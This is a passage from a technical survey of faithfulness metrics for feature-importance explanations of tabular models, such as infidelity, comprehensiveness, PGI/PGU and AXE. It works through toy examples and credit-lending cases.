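Yeh and colleagues knew about this. They call slope-like explanations "local" and share-like ones "global", and they convert a local explanation into a global one by multiplying each importance by its feature's distance from the baseline. Converting A this way gives B. Infidelity also has a version for shares, in which the entries of I are 1 for each removed feature and 0 for the rest. Under that version, B scores 0 and A scores 1.67. Yeh and colleagues report scores for the two kinds of explanation in separate tables because the two "capture subtly different aspects".

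Running both metrics on the same unconverted vectors ignores this distinction. SHAP values will then tend to score poorly on infidelity, and gradients will score poorly on faithfulness correlation, because of a mismatch in units. The conversion is not always reversible. A feature exactly at its baseline value has a share of 0 whatever its slope, so the slope can't be recovered from the share.

### The faithfulness estimate

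A simpler metric related to faithfulness correlation appeared two years earlier in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) removed features one at a time, recorded the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlated the drops with the importances. They compared LIME, SHAP and their own method on several standard tabular datasets. Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics, includes a "faithfulness estimate" that by default also changes one feature per step.

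Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own method was a network of the form f(x) = θ(x)·h(x), where h(x) is a list of features or learned concepts and θ(x) is a list of coefficients that can change from row to row. In such a network, a feature can be removed cleanly by setting its coefficient to 0. They concede that for other models removal is "not always meaningful", because something has to take the feature's place.

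The difference between slopes and shares complicates their choice of what to correlate. The network's relevance scores are the coefficients θ, which are slopes, but setting a coefficient to 0 removes the feature's share, which is the coefficient times the feature's value. The worked model has this form, with θ fixed at (2, 1, 0). If the test used the coefficients without multiplying them by the feature values, the model's own exact explanation would score only 0.33 on log-odds.

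Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, put a version of the metric into AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), an open-source toolkit from IBM. It works as follows:

1. Replace the most important feature with a base value that the user supplies, meant to carry no information.
2. Record the probability of the originally predicted class.
3. Put the feature back, and repeat with the next one.
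4. Compute −ρ(θ, p), where ρ is the Pearson correlation, θ is now the importance vector and p is the list of recorded probabilities.

The metric has a minus sign because removing an important feature should leave a low probability. For the worked row, the recorded probabilities are 0.731, 0.269 and 0.881, and the scores are 0.23 for A and 0.995 for B. B scores slightly below 1 because its importance values are shares of the log-odds, while the metric uses the probability.

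Step 3 is easy to get wrong. AIX360's documentation, *Metrics*, describes "incrementally removing" the features, which a programmer might take to mean that each feature stays removed. The probability would then keep falling as the metric moved to less important features, and B would score −0.94.

### Two metrics called monotonicity

AIX360 also contains a metric called monotonicity. It starts from the baseline row and restores the features with positive importance to their real values, in increasing order of importance. The probability of the predicted class should rise at each step. Arya and colleagues add the condition that the features should be independent and positively related to the decision.

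This is a weak test. On the worked model, B's order raises the log-odds from −2 to −1 and then to 2, and A's order raises them from −2 to 1 and then to 2, so both pass. In any additive model where the restored features all push the output up, the output rises whatever order they are restored in, so a random ranking of them would also pass. The test does catch a feature that has positive importance but lowers the probability. BEExAI has a more demanding variant, which measures how often a feature brings a larger improvement than a less important one. From the most important feature down, B's improvements are 3, 1 and 0, which decrease as the variant requires. A's are 1, 3 and 0, so A fails one of the two comparisons between neighbours.

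Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, use the name monotonicity for something else. They propose that a feature's importance should be proportional to how imprecise the prediction would become if nobody knew that feature's value. For each feature i they compute an expected loss

eᵢ = ∫ ℓ( f(x), f(x with feature i set to t) ) p(t) dt

where ℓ measures the error and p(t) is how often the value t occurs. Monotonicity is the Spearman correlation between these losses and the absolute importances. It needs no baseline, since it averages over all the values that the feature could have had, and Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez criticise infidelity for requiring one.

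With squared error on the worked model's log-odds, each expected loss is the coefficient squared times (value² + 1), which gives 5, 10 and 0. B ranks the features in the same order and scores 1, while A scores 0.5. But this metric doesn't always favour shares, because a feature's expected loss is neither its slope nor its share. If x2 were 1.2 instead of 3, the contributions would be (1, 1.2, 0), with x2 still first, but the expected losses would be 5, 2.44 and 0, with x1 first. A would then score 1 and B 0.5.

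The distribution p(t) can be independent of the other features or depend on them. In the worked table, x1 can be inferred from x3, so the expected loss from removing x1 falls from 5 to 0 when p(t) depends on the other features.

A companion metric, non-sensitivity, counts the features for which exactly one of importance and expected loss is zero. When p(t) does not depend on the other features, A and B both score 0, which is perfect, and C scores 2, because it assigns zero importance to x1 and non-zero importance to x3. The size of the importance doesn't affect the count, so a value of 0.0001 for x3, perhaps from sampling noise, is as much of an error as a value of 2.

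Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried both metrics on a known function of six inputs, (2/3)·exp(a + b) − d·sin(c) + c, which ignores the other two inputs. They explained its value at a = 0.24, b = 0.48, c = 0.56 and d = 0.99:

| Explainer | Monotonicity | Non-sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | 0.99 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.82 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0 |
| Random importances | 0.12 | 2 |

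They fault integrated gradients for ranking a below c and d, since the exponential term varies most. But from an all-zero baseline, the formula gives about 0.23, 0.47, 0.30 and −0.27. The share of a is small because its value, 0.24, is close to 0. The method's score of 0.59 seems to be another case in which an explainer correctly measures something other than what the metric tests. The order of the explainers was also different on a classifier of news articles, where gradients scored 0.00, integrated gradients 0.20 and gradient × input 0.35. Each set of results comes from a single input, so they are better evidence of how the metrics behave than of which explainer to use.

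### Errors that the scores miss

Correlation doesn't depend on scale or on constant shifts. Multiplying B by 10 or adding 5 to every entry leaves its faithfulness correlation at 1. The shifted values, (6, 8, 5), give a large importance to a feature that the model doesn't use, an error that non-sensitivity detects. Correlation is also undefined when every importance is equal, as Shanklin and colleagues note, so a perfect explanation of a model whose features contribute equally gets no score.

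Infidelity depends on scale, so normalising the importances, which many people do without thinking, can change it. Quantus' *User guidelines* list normalisation among the settings that usually change results significantly, along with the choice of perturbation and whether importances keep their signs. Dividing A by its largest entry gives (1, 0.5, 0) and raises its infidelity from 0 to 0.0125, but does not change a correlation. Ignoring signs can also affect scores. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's monotonicity uses absolute values, so (−1, −3, 0) scores as well as B does.

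Metrics that change one feature at a time miss interactions. Shanklin and colleagues describe a loan applicant whose short credit history and high use of credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Past delinquency and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. The Shapley values are (2, 2, 3, 2.5), because the two interacting features split their joint effect. Replacing one feature at a time lowers the log-odds by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, because replacing either interacting feature removes the whole joint effect. The faithfulness correlation is then −0.75, but for the same Shapley values it rises to 0.45 when the metric replaces two features at a time and to 0.95 when it replaces three. For an additive model, the set size makes no difference, provided that the metric tries every set of that size and leaves at least one feature unchanged.

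Larger sets don't fully solve the problem, because one number per feature can only represent additive changes. For example, if the model is x1 × x2, the row is (1, 1) and the baseline is 0, removing x1, x2 or both lowers the output by 1 each time. To predict all three changes, the two importance values would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible. The best compromise under squared error, with the three removals weighted equally, is (2/3, 2/3), which still has an infidelity of 0.11. A poor score can therefore result from the model's structure rather than a fault in the explainer.

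Averaging can also hide rare errors, even large ones. Suppose the worked model also subtracted 2 from the log-odds whenever x3 fell below 0.267. The small noise in the infidelity example would trigger this rule about once in 100 draws. A gives x3 no importance, so its values would not reflect the rule, yet its infidelity would be about 0.04. That is better than B's 0.05 on the original model, even though the rule can lower this applicant's probability from 88% to 50%. Reporting the largest error next to the average would help.

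### When the explainer and the metric share a perturbation

Minimising infidelity is a regression problem. The predicted changes are a weighted sum of the entries of I, so the importance vector with the lowest possible infidelity is the set of coefficients from a least-squares fit of the actual changes to the perturbations:

φ* = E[ I Iᵀ ]⁻¹ · E[ I · ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]

Each choice of perturbation gives its own winner, and Yeh and colleagues proved that several of the winners are existing explainers:

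| Perturbation | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
| --- | --- |
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | Gradients |
| One feature at a time set to 0 | Feature ablation, after multiplying by the feature values |
| Random sets of features set to 0, with Kernel SHAP's weights | Shapley values, after the same multiplication |
| All features moved to the baseline together | Any explanation whose shares add up to the total change |

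They present this as a unification of the field, and it is one, but it also means that the choice of perturbation determines which explainer is best. In the model x1 × x2, ablation returns (1, 1) and SHAP returns (½, ½). If the metric removes one feature at a time, ablation predicts each fall in output exactly, while SHAP's predictions are each too low by ½. If it removes both together, SHAP predicts the fall exactly and ablation predicts twice the actual fall. Faithfulness correlation also depends on the perturbation in this way. With sets of one feature, it compares the importances with a list of ablation results, so ablation with the same baseline scores 1 on any model for which the score is defined.

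For example, Yeh and colleagues fitted an explanation to the metric's own noisy baseline on images of handwritten digits. It had an infidelity of 0.51, compared with 1.52 for the best of the other methods. In a separate comparison, an explanation fitted to the removal of square patches scored 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP. Yeh and colleagues describe both results as "expected", since the lower-scoring explanations had minimised the quantity that the metric measures. When they switched to SHAP's perturbation, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. None of these results shows that one explainer is more faithful than another in general.

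Proponents of this view reply that an explainer only needs to be faithful for the specific question a user is asking. If an applicant wants to know what the model would have predicted with an average level of debt and everything else unchanged, ablation with the mean as its baseline answers that question exactly. A metric that uses the same replacement should therefore rank this method first and give lower scores to explainers that answer a different question.

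One of Yeh and colleagues' experiments supports this. They trained two classifiers on images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and tried to work out which half each classifier was using. The relevant perturbation was clearly the removal of one half. The explanation that minimised infidelity for that perturbation had an infidelity of 0 by construction, and with it people answered correctly 88% of the time. With gradients, smoothed gradients and integrated gradients, they were right 47%, 50% and 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

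The circularity was harmless because the researchers started with a question and derived the perturbation from it. A high score then means only that the explainer carried out the intended calculation. This is still worth checking for methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, which can be inaccurate when they draw too few samples. This argument is much weaker when the perturbation is a software default. In Quantus, the default baseline for the faithfulness estimate is "black", which is a sensible replacement for a pixel but not an obvious one for a person's age.

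## The view that the top-ranked features should control the prediction

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test all the numbers in an importance vector, but the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed paid more attention to which features ranked highest. A third view of faithfulness therefore focuses on those features. If income and debt are the two highest-ranked features in an explanation, changing them should change the prediction, and changing the others should make little difference.

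Lending law provides the clearest case for this view. An American lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice of the "principal reasons". According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of the rules requires reasons that "relate only to those factors actually scored" and forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that lists "high existing debt" and "short credit history" makes no numerical claim that could be tested with infidelity. If the notice is wrong, it has probably named a factor that didn't matter or omitted one that did, and the metrics in this group can be used to test for both errors.

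Because the approach uses only rankings, it can also score LIME's coefficients alongside SHAP's shares, and multiplying an importance vector by 10 doesn't change the score. But it ignores how far apart the importances are, so (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1.01, 0) always get the same score.

### Adding noise or removing features

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations were less accurate for some groups of people, such as women, than for others. For models without readable coefficients, they added a little random noise to every feature outside the top k and measured how much the predicted probability changed. A large change meant that the explanation had missed an important feature. They called the average change "prediction gap fidelity", although a lower score means a more faithful explanation.

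Agarwal and colleagues adopted this metric in OpenXAI as PGU, the prediction gap on unimportant features, and paired it with PGI, the prediction gap on important features. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the top-k features in the explanation.
2. Add a small amount of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to those features for PGI, or to all the others for PGU.
3. Record the absolute change in the predicted probability.
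4. Average over the possible noise.

A high PGI and a low PGU are good. Agarwal and colleagues report the area under the curve over every k, as they do for their agreement scores.

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, introduced a pair of metrics that delete words instead of adding noise. A model for tables needs a value in every column, so the tabular versions put a baseline value in place of each deleted feature:

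comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with the top-k features at the baseline)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with all the other features at the baseline)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction weakens when the named features are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that little of the prediction is lost when only those features remain. *ERASER* sets k to the average number of words that people highlighted in each dataset. Tables have no such highlights, and *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) uses the top 30% of features.

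PGI counts a change in either direction, but comprehensiveness rewards only a fall. This matters when a feature pushes against the prediction. In the worked model, the row (−1, 5, −1) has log-odds of 1 and contributions of (−2, 5, 0). The top two features by absolute contribution are x2 and x1, and replacing both with the baseline of 0 lowers the probability by 0.612. Replacing x2 and x3 lowers it by 0.713, because x1 still pulls the probability down. An explanation with the unused x3 in its top two therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness than one that correctly includes x1.

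One response is to rank features by signed importance, so that only those supporting the prediction can reach the top. Sithakoul and colleagues keep the signs for classifiers but drop them for models that predict a number, where a fall in the output is no more meaningful than a rise. Signed rankings suit a notice that lists reasons for a refusal, but they are less useful to an auditor who wants to know everything that affected the decision.

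### Scores for the whole ranking

Other metrics remove features one after another, from the most important to the least, without putting any back. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the fall in the output after each removal:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x with the top-k features removed) ], for k = 0, 1, …, L

A high AOPC is good because it means the output fell early. The metric comes from image research, where each feature was a square of pixels and researchers removed it by filling it with random values. The deletion score and selectivity use the same sequence of removals but measure the area under the curve of the remaining output, so low values are good. With the same steps and weights, the deletion score equals the original output minus AOPC.

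Insertion works in the other direction, starting from a row of baseline values and restoring the features in order of importance. A high area is good because it means the first few features recovered most of the output.

| Metric | What changes | What stays | Good score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGI | Top-k features, by noise | All other features | High |
| PGU | All other features, by noise | Top-k features | Low |
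| Comprehensiveness | Top-k features, to the baseline | All other features | High |
| Sufficiency | All other features, to the baseline | Top-k features | Low |
| AOPC | Features in turn, from the top, to a replacement value | Lower-ranked features | High |
| Deletion area, selectivity | The same as for AOPC | The same as for AOPC | Low |
| Insertion area | Features in turn, from the top, back to their real values | Lower-ranked features, at the baseline | High |
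| Ablation curve | Features in turn, from the top, in every test row | Lower-ranked features | Steep early fall in performance |

Unlike the others, the ablation curve tracks the model's performance, such as its accuracy, over a whole test set, so it depends on the true labels as well as on the model. If a model wrongly refuses an applicant because of a mistyped income, a faithful explanation puts income first, but replacing that income may correct the prediction and raise the accuracy.

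A steep curve can also be misleading. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,350 ablation experiments on five tables, using neural networks, three explainers and three replacement values: the column's median, a random draw from the column, and the value furthest from the original. With the furthest values, the model's performance on a synthetic table collapsed within the first 15% of features replaced and fell below that of a model trained on shuffled labels. Hameed and colleagues conclude that such a collapse probably results from inputs unlike the training data, and so is weak evidence of the explanation's quality.

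They propose three checks on an ablation curve. The first ignores any part of the curve below the shuffled-label model's performance. The second adds four columns of random numbers to the table before training and disregards features that rank below the best of these. The third compares the curve with one produced by removing features in random order. In their experiments on individual explanations, the area that failed the first check averaged 0.024 with the furthest values, 0.007 with medians and 0.008 with random draws.

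### How the size of the change decides the winner

For the worked row, (0.5, 3, 0.5), explanation A ranks x1 first, B ranks x2 first, and C ranks x3, the unused copy, first. The PGI and PGU scores below use a fixed shift of −0.1 instead of random noise to keep the arithmetic short. The first four rows below use k = 1, and the last two average over all four steps of the curve, from no features to three.

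| Metric | Good score | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGI | High | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0 |
| PGU | Low | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Comprehensiveness | High | 0.150 | 0.612 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | Low | 0.612 | 0.150 | 0.762 |
| AOPC | High | 0.418 | 0.534 | 0.343 |
| Insertion | High | 0.537 | 0.653 | 0.463 |

C does worst on every metric, which counts in favour of all the metrics, since the model never uses x3. Of the other two, A does better on PGI and PGU, and B does better on the metrics that use the baseline.

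The reversal comes from how far each feature moves. When both features shift by the same amount, whether by −0.1 or by much more, x1 has the larger effect because its coefficient is twice as large. Replacing the features with their baseline values moves x1 by 0.5 and x2 by 3. The effect of x2 is larger whenever it moves more than twice as far as x1, and here it moves six times as far. With k = 2, A and B both select x1 and x2, so the disagreement disappears.

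In any logistic regression, adding independent Gaussian noise of equal variance to a set of features changes the log-odds by a random amount whose variance is proportional to the sum of those features' squared coefficients. The k features with the largest absolute coefficients therefore give the highest possible PGI and the lowest possible PGU. On such a model, these metrics favor the same features as a ground truth based on the coefficients, even though calculating them doesn't require the coefficients.

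The overall size of the noise matters more when the model isn't linear. A decision tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds. If an applicant's income is 40,000 and the nearest threshold is 30,000, noise of a few hundred will almost never affect the prediction, so income will have a PGI close to 0. Replacing the income with an average of 25,000 could reverse the decision. A PGI score therefore means little without the noise level and the value of k, even for one model and one explanation.

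### When the named features matter but are not enough

Shanklin and colleagues separate metrics that test dependence from those that test retained support. PGI, comprehensiveness and AOPC test dependence, or whether disturbing the named features changes the output. Sufficiency and insertion test retained support, or whether the named features alone can maintain the output. PGU resembles sufficiency but is milder, because it disturbs the other features without removing them.

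An explanation can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a recent bankruptcy (a) or an unpaid tax bill (b), and a third column (c) has no effect. An applicant has a 1 in all three columns, the baseline is 0, and the output is 1 for a refusal. The next table shows the scores for an explanation that names one feature, both under this rule and under one where the lender refuses only people with both problems.

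| Rule | Feature named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a OR b | a | 0 | 0 |
| a OR b | c | 0 | 1 |
| a AND b | a | 1 | 1 |
| a AND b | c | 0 | 1 |

Under the OR rule, the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal, so an explanation that names it gets a perfect sufficiency score. But it gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score because the tax bill still leads to a refusal when the bankruptcy is removed. An explanation that names the irrelevant column gets the same comprehensiveness score. Under the AND rule, sufficiency has the same weakness.

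Naming both a and b gives perfect scores under either rule. Scoring the whole ranking helps only partly. Under the OR rule, the order a, b, c has an AOPC of 0.5, while a, c, b and c, a, b both have 0.25. An explainer therefore scores higher if it ranks both real causes at the top, but not if it gets only the first one right.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two sets of features differently only when the effect of one feature depends on another. If the features' contributions to the log-odds are additive, comprehensiveness rises and sufficiency falls as the total contribution of the named features grows, so the two metrics must rank any two sets in the same order, as they do for the worked model.

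Shanklin and colleagues' loan example has such an interaction, because a short credit history and high use of credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only together. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for a refusal by their Shapley values. Since these split the 4 equally, a notice with two reasons would name delinquency, which adds 3, and inquiries, which add 2.5. On the log-odds, its scores compare with those of another possible notice as follows:

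| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Delinquency and high use of credit | 7 | 6.5 |

Sufficiency favours the first notice, and comprehensiveness favours the second. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the first notice would give the applicant no reason to check the record of their credit use for a mistake, even if correcting one would lower the log-odds by 4. That is a good argument for dependence when a notice is meant to help people correct errors. It doesn't settle every case, because under an OR rule correcting one entry doesn't change the prediction.

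How an explanation will be used can help decide between the two tests. Subhash and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to reduce their risk of heart disease. Each item on the patient's list should change the prediction, so false positives are harmful. A scientist studying how proteins interact may prefer a longer list with some false positives to one that misses a promising lead. Dependence seems closer to what the patient needs. A test such as sufficiency or PGU, which penalises an explanation for leaving out important features, is more useful to the scientist.

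Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank explainers differently on real models. *ERASER* compared gradients and attention weights as ways of ranking words in movie reviews for the same neural network. Attention weights control how much the network draws on each word. Gradients did better on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129), and attention did better on sufficiency (0.097 against 0.112), where lower is better. A random ranking did much worse on both, scoring 0.058 on comprehensiveness and 0.330 on sufficiency.

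### Categories, one-hot columns and near-copies

Gaussian noise makes sense for income or age, but not for a column that records whether someone owns a home. Adding noise to a 1 might produce 1.07, which isn't a valid value for that column. An alternative is to flip the category with a fixed probability, but this requires choosing a probability that makes the flips comparable to a given amount of noise.

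How often the metric flips a binary feature can determine the ranking, even when the model stays the same. Suppose the worked model had a fourth feature, home ownership, with a coefficient of 1, and the applicant was an owner and still had log-odds of 2. Flipping ownership would lower the probability by 0.150. If the metric flips it 10% of the time, the average change is 0.015, which falls between the changes of 0.023 for x1 and 0.011 for x2 from a shift of −0.1. If the metric flips it 20% of the time, the average change is 0.030, and ownership ranks first.

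Baseline replacement has its own problem with categorical features. The mean of a yes/no column might be 0.6, which is not a valid answer. Hameed and colleagues use the most common category instead. This keeps the value valid, but when a row already has that category, the replacement changes nothing. An explanation then gets no comprehensiveness credit for naming the feature, even if the model relies on it heavily.

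Most models also need categories in numerical form. One-hot encoding turns a feature with six possible values into six columns, with a 1 in the column for the row's value and 0 in the others. Adult, a census table used to predict income, has six numerical features and eight categorical ones. Encoding expands the categorical features into 100 columns, for a total of 106. The top 30% would then be about 32 columns instead of about four features. Perturbing the columns separately can also produce a row with two occupations or none.

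Hameed and colleagues recommend adding up the importances of the columns that belong to each feature, ranking the original features, and replacing each category with another valid one. In their example, this produced smoother ablation curves and ranked more of the features above the random columns.

Adding up the scores of a feature's categories works for contributions but can fail for gradients. Suppose the housing categories "owner", "tenant" and "other" have coefficients of 1, 0 and −1. Their sum is 0, which suggests that housing doesn't matter, although changing an owner to a tenant lowers the log-odds by 1. With "tenant" as the baseline, an owner's contributions are 1, 0 and 0, which correctly add up to 1. An explainer that reports gradients therefore needs a different rule, such as taking the largest difference between the gradient for the row's category and the gradient for any other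 category.

Correlated columns are another problem, because when one is replaced, the model can still use the other. The formula −2 + x1 + x2 + x3 gives the same output as the worked model on every row of the table, but it splits x1's role between x1 and its copy, x3. For the row (1, 1.5, 1), replacing x1 in the original model lowers the log-odds by 2, and replacing x2 lowers them by 1.5. In the new model, replacing x1 or x3 alone lowers them by 1, so x2 becomes the top feature. An explanation that names x2 would pass a comprehensiveness test with k = 1, but readers might not realise that the duplicated measurement matters more in total.

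The effect is stronger if a model uses the larger of x1 and x3. Replacing either one alone then leaves the prediction for this row unchanged, as under the OR rule. Retraining the model after each removal, as some image benchmarks do, wouldn't help. A new model without x1 could use x3 instead and perform just as well. Hameed and colleagues also object that retraining departs from the aim of explaining the existing model.

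A better remedy is to treat closely related columns as one feature. The Wells Fargo procedure, for example, combines several measures of credit history into a single factor before ranking the reasons. Grouping also avoids some of the impossible rows that arise when a metric changes one related column but not the other. It doesn't help with models built to behave differently on artificial rows, which can mislead any metric of this kind.

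### Comparing explainers

Sithakoul and colleagues used these metrics to compare explainers on about 50 public classification and regression datasets. They trained a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees on each dataset, explained 1,000 test rows and repeated this with five random seeds. They counted how often each explainer came first.

On the neural networks, SHAP came first on more than 59% of the datasets for comprehensiveness, for sufficiency and for the area under an ablation curve. No other explainer came first on more than 12%. SHAP also did best on the boosted trees, where its only rivals were LIME and Kernel SHAP. (The winning version estimates Shapley values by sampling the orders in which features arrive, unlike Kernel SHAP's regression.)

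Agarwal and colleagues' results point the other way. These are their PGI and PGU scores for the logistic regression trained on the HELOC credit data:

| Explainer | PGI (high is good) | PGU (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Gradient × input | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.039 | 0.098 |

SHAP was only slightly better than a random ranking here. The explainers at the top of this table are again the ones that recover the model's coefficients. The two studies used different models and datasets, but much of the conflict probably comes from the metrics, because adding equal noise to the features favours explainers that report slopes, while replacing features with a baseline favours explainers that report contributions. Sithakoul and colleagues' results contain a similar reversal. On infidelity, which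 multiplies importances by noise, the gradient explainer came first most often for neural networks, on 45% of the datasets.

SHAP may also have benefited from the choice of baseline. Sithakoul and colleagues' metrics replace features with zero, on the grounds that zero inputs tend to give neural networks an output near zero. That reason doesn't apply to decision trees. They also rescaled the columns by quantile, which can put zero at a column's median or its minimum, depending on the settings. Captum, the library that supplied their explainers, also uses zero as its default baseline. If they kept that default, SHAP measured contributions from the same baseline that the metrics used to test them.

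Counting first places also hides how close the results were. On a table of diamond prices, SHAP scored 0.110 for comprehensiveness on the neural network and integrated gradients scored 0.105, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.005 across the five runs. Both had a sufficiency score of 0.068. Integrated gradients needs far fewer runs of the model than sampled Shapley values, so speed could be a better reason than either score to choose between them for that network.

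## The view that only real data should be used to test explanations

Infidelity, comprehensiveness, PGI and PGU all change only some of a row's features. When columns are related, this often produces a row that could never occur. For example, setting x1 to 0 in the worked row, (0.5, 3, 0.5), gives (0, 3, 0.5), although x1 and x3 are equal in every row of the table. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data in which filling in features separately can create a husband who has never married.

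A classifier will return a probability for this person, but its training did nothing to make that probability sensible. A fourth view of faithfulness is therefore that tests should use only on-manifold rows, which resemble rows in the data. These are the rows the model classifies in actual use.

### What a model does on rows that never occur

The worked table shows how little the data constrain a model's predictions for inputs outside the table. x1 equals x3 in every row, so adding 100 × (x1 − x3) to the formula changes none of the predictions for those rows. The new formula is −2 + 102·x1 + x2 − 100·x3. For the worked row, setting x1 to 0 lowers the original model's log-odds by 1 and the new model's by 51. A metric based on this drop would give very different results for two models that make the same prediction for everyone in the table.

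Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give the general version of this argument in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If n features vary in only d independent directions, they satisfy n − d constraints such as x1 − x3 = 0. Adding expressions like x1 − x3 to the model's formula therefore doesn't change its predictions on the data. Frye and colleagues call the use of unrealistic rows a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem", especially for neural networks, which can behave erratically outside the data they were trained on.

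They also tested the problem on outlier detection, using 10,000 artificial rows with 20 features. In a normal row, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to separate outliers from normal rows perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features as the most important. Ordinary SHAP, which combines features from different rows, got this wrong for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more. A version that kept to realistic rows made far fewer errors. Combining features from different rows had created new outliers, which distorted the calculation.

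In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to methods that shuffle a column's values freely among the rows. They propose restricted alternatives that require the model to extrapolate less or not at all.

### AXE and its three principles

AXE is a metric that doesn't change any rows. Rawal and colleagues based it on three principles. One is local contextualization, their requirement that a metric allow for explanations that change with the row. The other two are:

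- **Model relativism:** when the model changes, a metric should not always prefer that the explanation stay the same.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** when only the model's off-manifold behaviour changes, an explanation's score should not change.

Their objections to using a model's coefficients as an answer key rest on local contextualization and model relativism. In their assessment, PGI and PGU meet those requirements but break on-manifold evaluation, and AXE satisfies all three principles. AXE has two settings: n, the number of top-ranked features, and k, which here means the number of neighbours. The calculation has five steps:

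1. Take the n features with the largest absolute importance in a row's explanation.
2. Keep only those columns of the dataset.
3. Find the k rows that are closest to the row in those columns.
4. Use the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the row.
5. Repeat for every row, and report the share of correct guesses.

If glucose matters most to a patient's diabetes prediction, other patients with similar glucose readings should mostly get the same prediction. The score uses the model's predictions for these patients rather than their true diagnoses, so it doesn't depend on whether the model is right. Rawal and colleagues took the idea from user studies, which suggest that a useful explanation helps people predict what a model will do. As with PGI and PGU, researchers can report the area under the curve across all values of n.

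For the diabetes patient whose four explanations disagreed, AXE with n = 4 and k = 5 scored SHAP at 1.0, integrated gradients at 0.8, LIME at 0.6 and Gradients at 0.4. Each of the five neighbours accounts for 0.2 of the score, so SHAP apparently leads integrated gradients by only one patient.

AXE can also distinguish between explanations A and B of the worked row, for which the model predicts the positive class. Suppose the table is large, x1 and x2 follow bell curves, and n = 1. A ranks x1 first, but only 16% of rows with x1 near 0.5 have a positive prediction, so the guess is wrong. B ranks x2 first, and 69% of rows with x2 near 3 have a positive prediction, so the guess is right. A lists the slopes correctly, but it does badly because a feature's slope doesn't show whether this row's value of that feature is unusual enough to determine the class.

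AXE scores can look high when one class is much more common than the other. In this table, the model predicts the negative class for 81% of rows. If an explainer always named an added column of random numbers, then with enough neighbours the guess would always be "negative", and the explainer would score 0.81. An AXE score is therefore easier to interpret next to the share of the most common prediction.

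Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with PGI on a simpler table with two features and four clusters of rows, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model predicted the positive class whenever the first feature was above 0. For the row (2, 2), neighbours chosen on the first feature were all positive, while those chosen on the second were mixed, so AXE correctly favoured the first feature for every k they tried. PGI was 0 for both features until the noise was large enough to move the row's first feature past 0. By then, many of the altered rows fell in the empty space between the clusters. Choosing the right amount of noise would have required knowing roughly what the model did, which the explanation was supposed to reveal.

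### A test on models that behave differently off the manifold

Rawal and colleagues then tested AXE, PGI and PGU on ten cases from three datasets: German Credit, COMPAS, and Communities and Crime. The models used a protected feature on real data (gender in German Credit, race in the other two) but behaved differently on unrealistic inputs.

The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, each naming a single feature. A metric passed a case if it scored the correct explanations, which named the protected feature, better on average than false ones that named one or two particular other features.

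| Dataset | Cases | PGI failures | PGU failures | AXE failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| COMPAS | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Communities and Crime | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

AXE's margins were wide. The correct explanations scored between 0.955 and 1, and the false ones between 0.680 and 0.765. Some of PGU's failures were narrow. In one COMPAS case, the correct explanations scored 0.481 and the false ones 0.479 (lower is better). In another, the correct explanations tied with one set of false ones at 0.520.

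The pass rule was also lenient on PGI, because it ignored explanations that named any of the remaining features. If the correct explanations had also needed to score better than those, PGI would have failed six cases, including one tie, and PGU would have failed eight, while AXE would still have passed all ten.

However, the test defines the correct explanation by the models' on-manifold behaviour. In their 2026 follow-up, Rawal and colleagues write that the models "genuinely used different features" on off-manifold rows, and that explanations of those rows ought to differ. AXE does not use such rows, while PGI and PGU depend on them. When PGI scored a different feature higher, it may have correctly measured the model's response to the altered rows.

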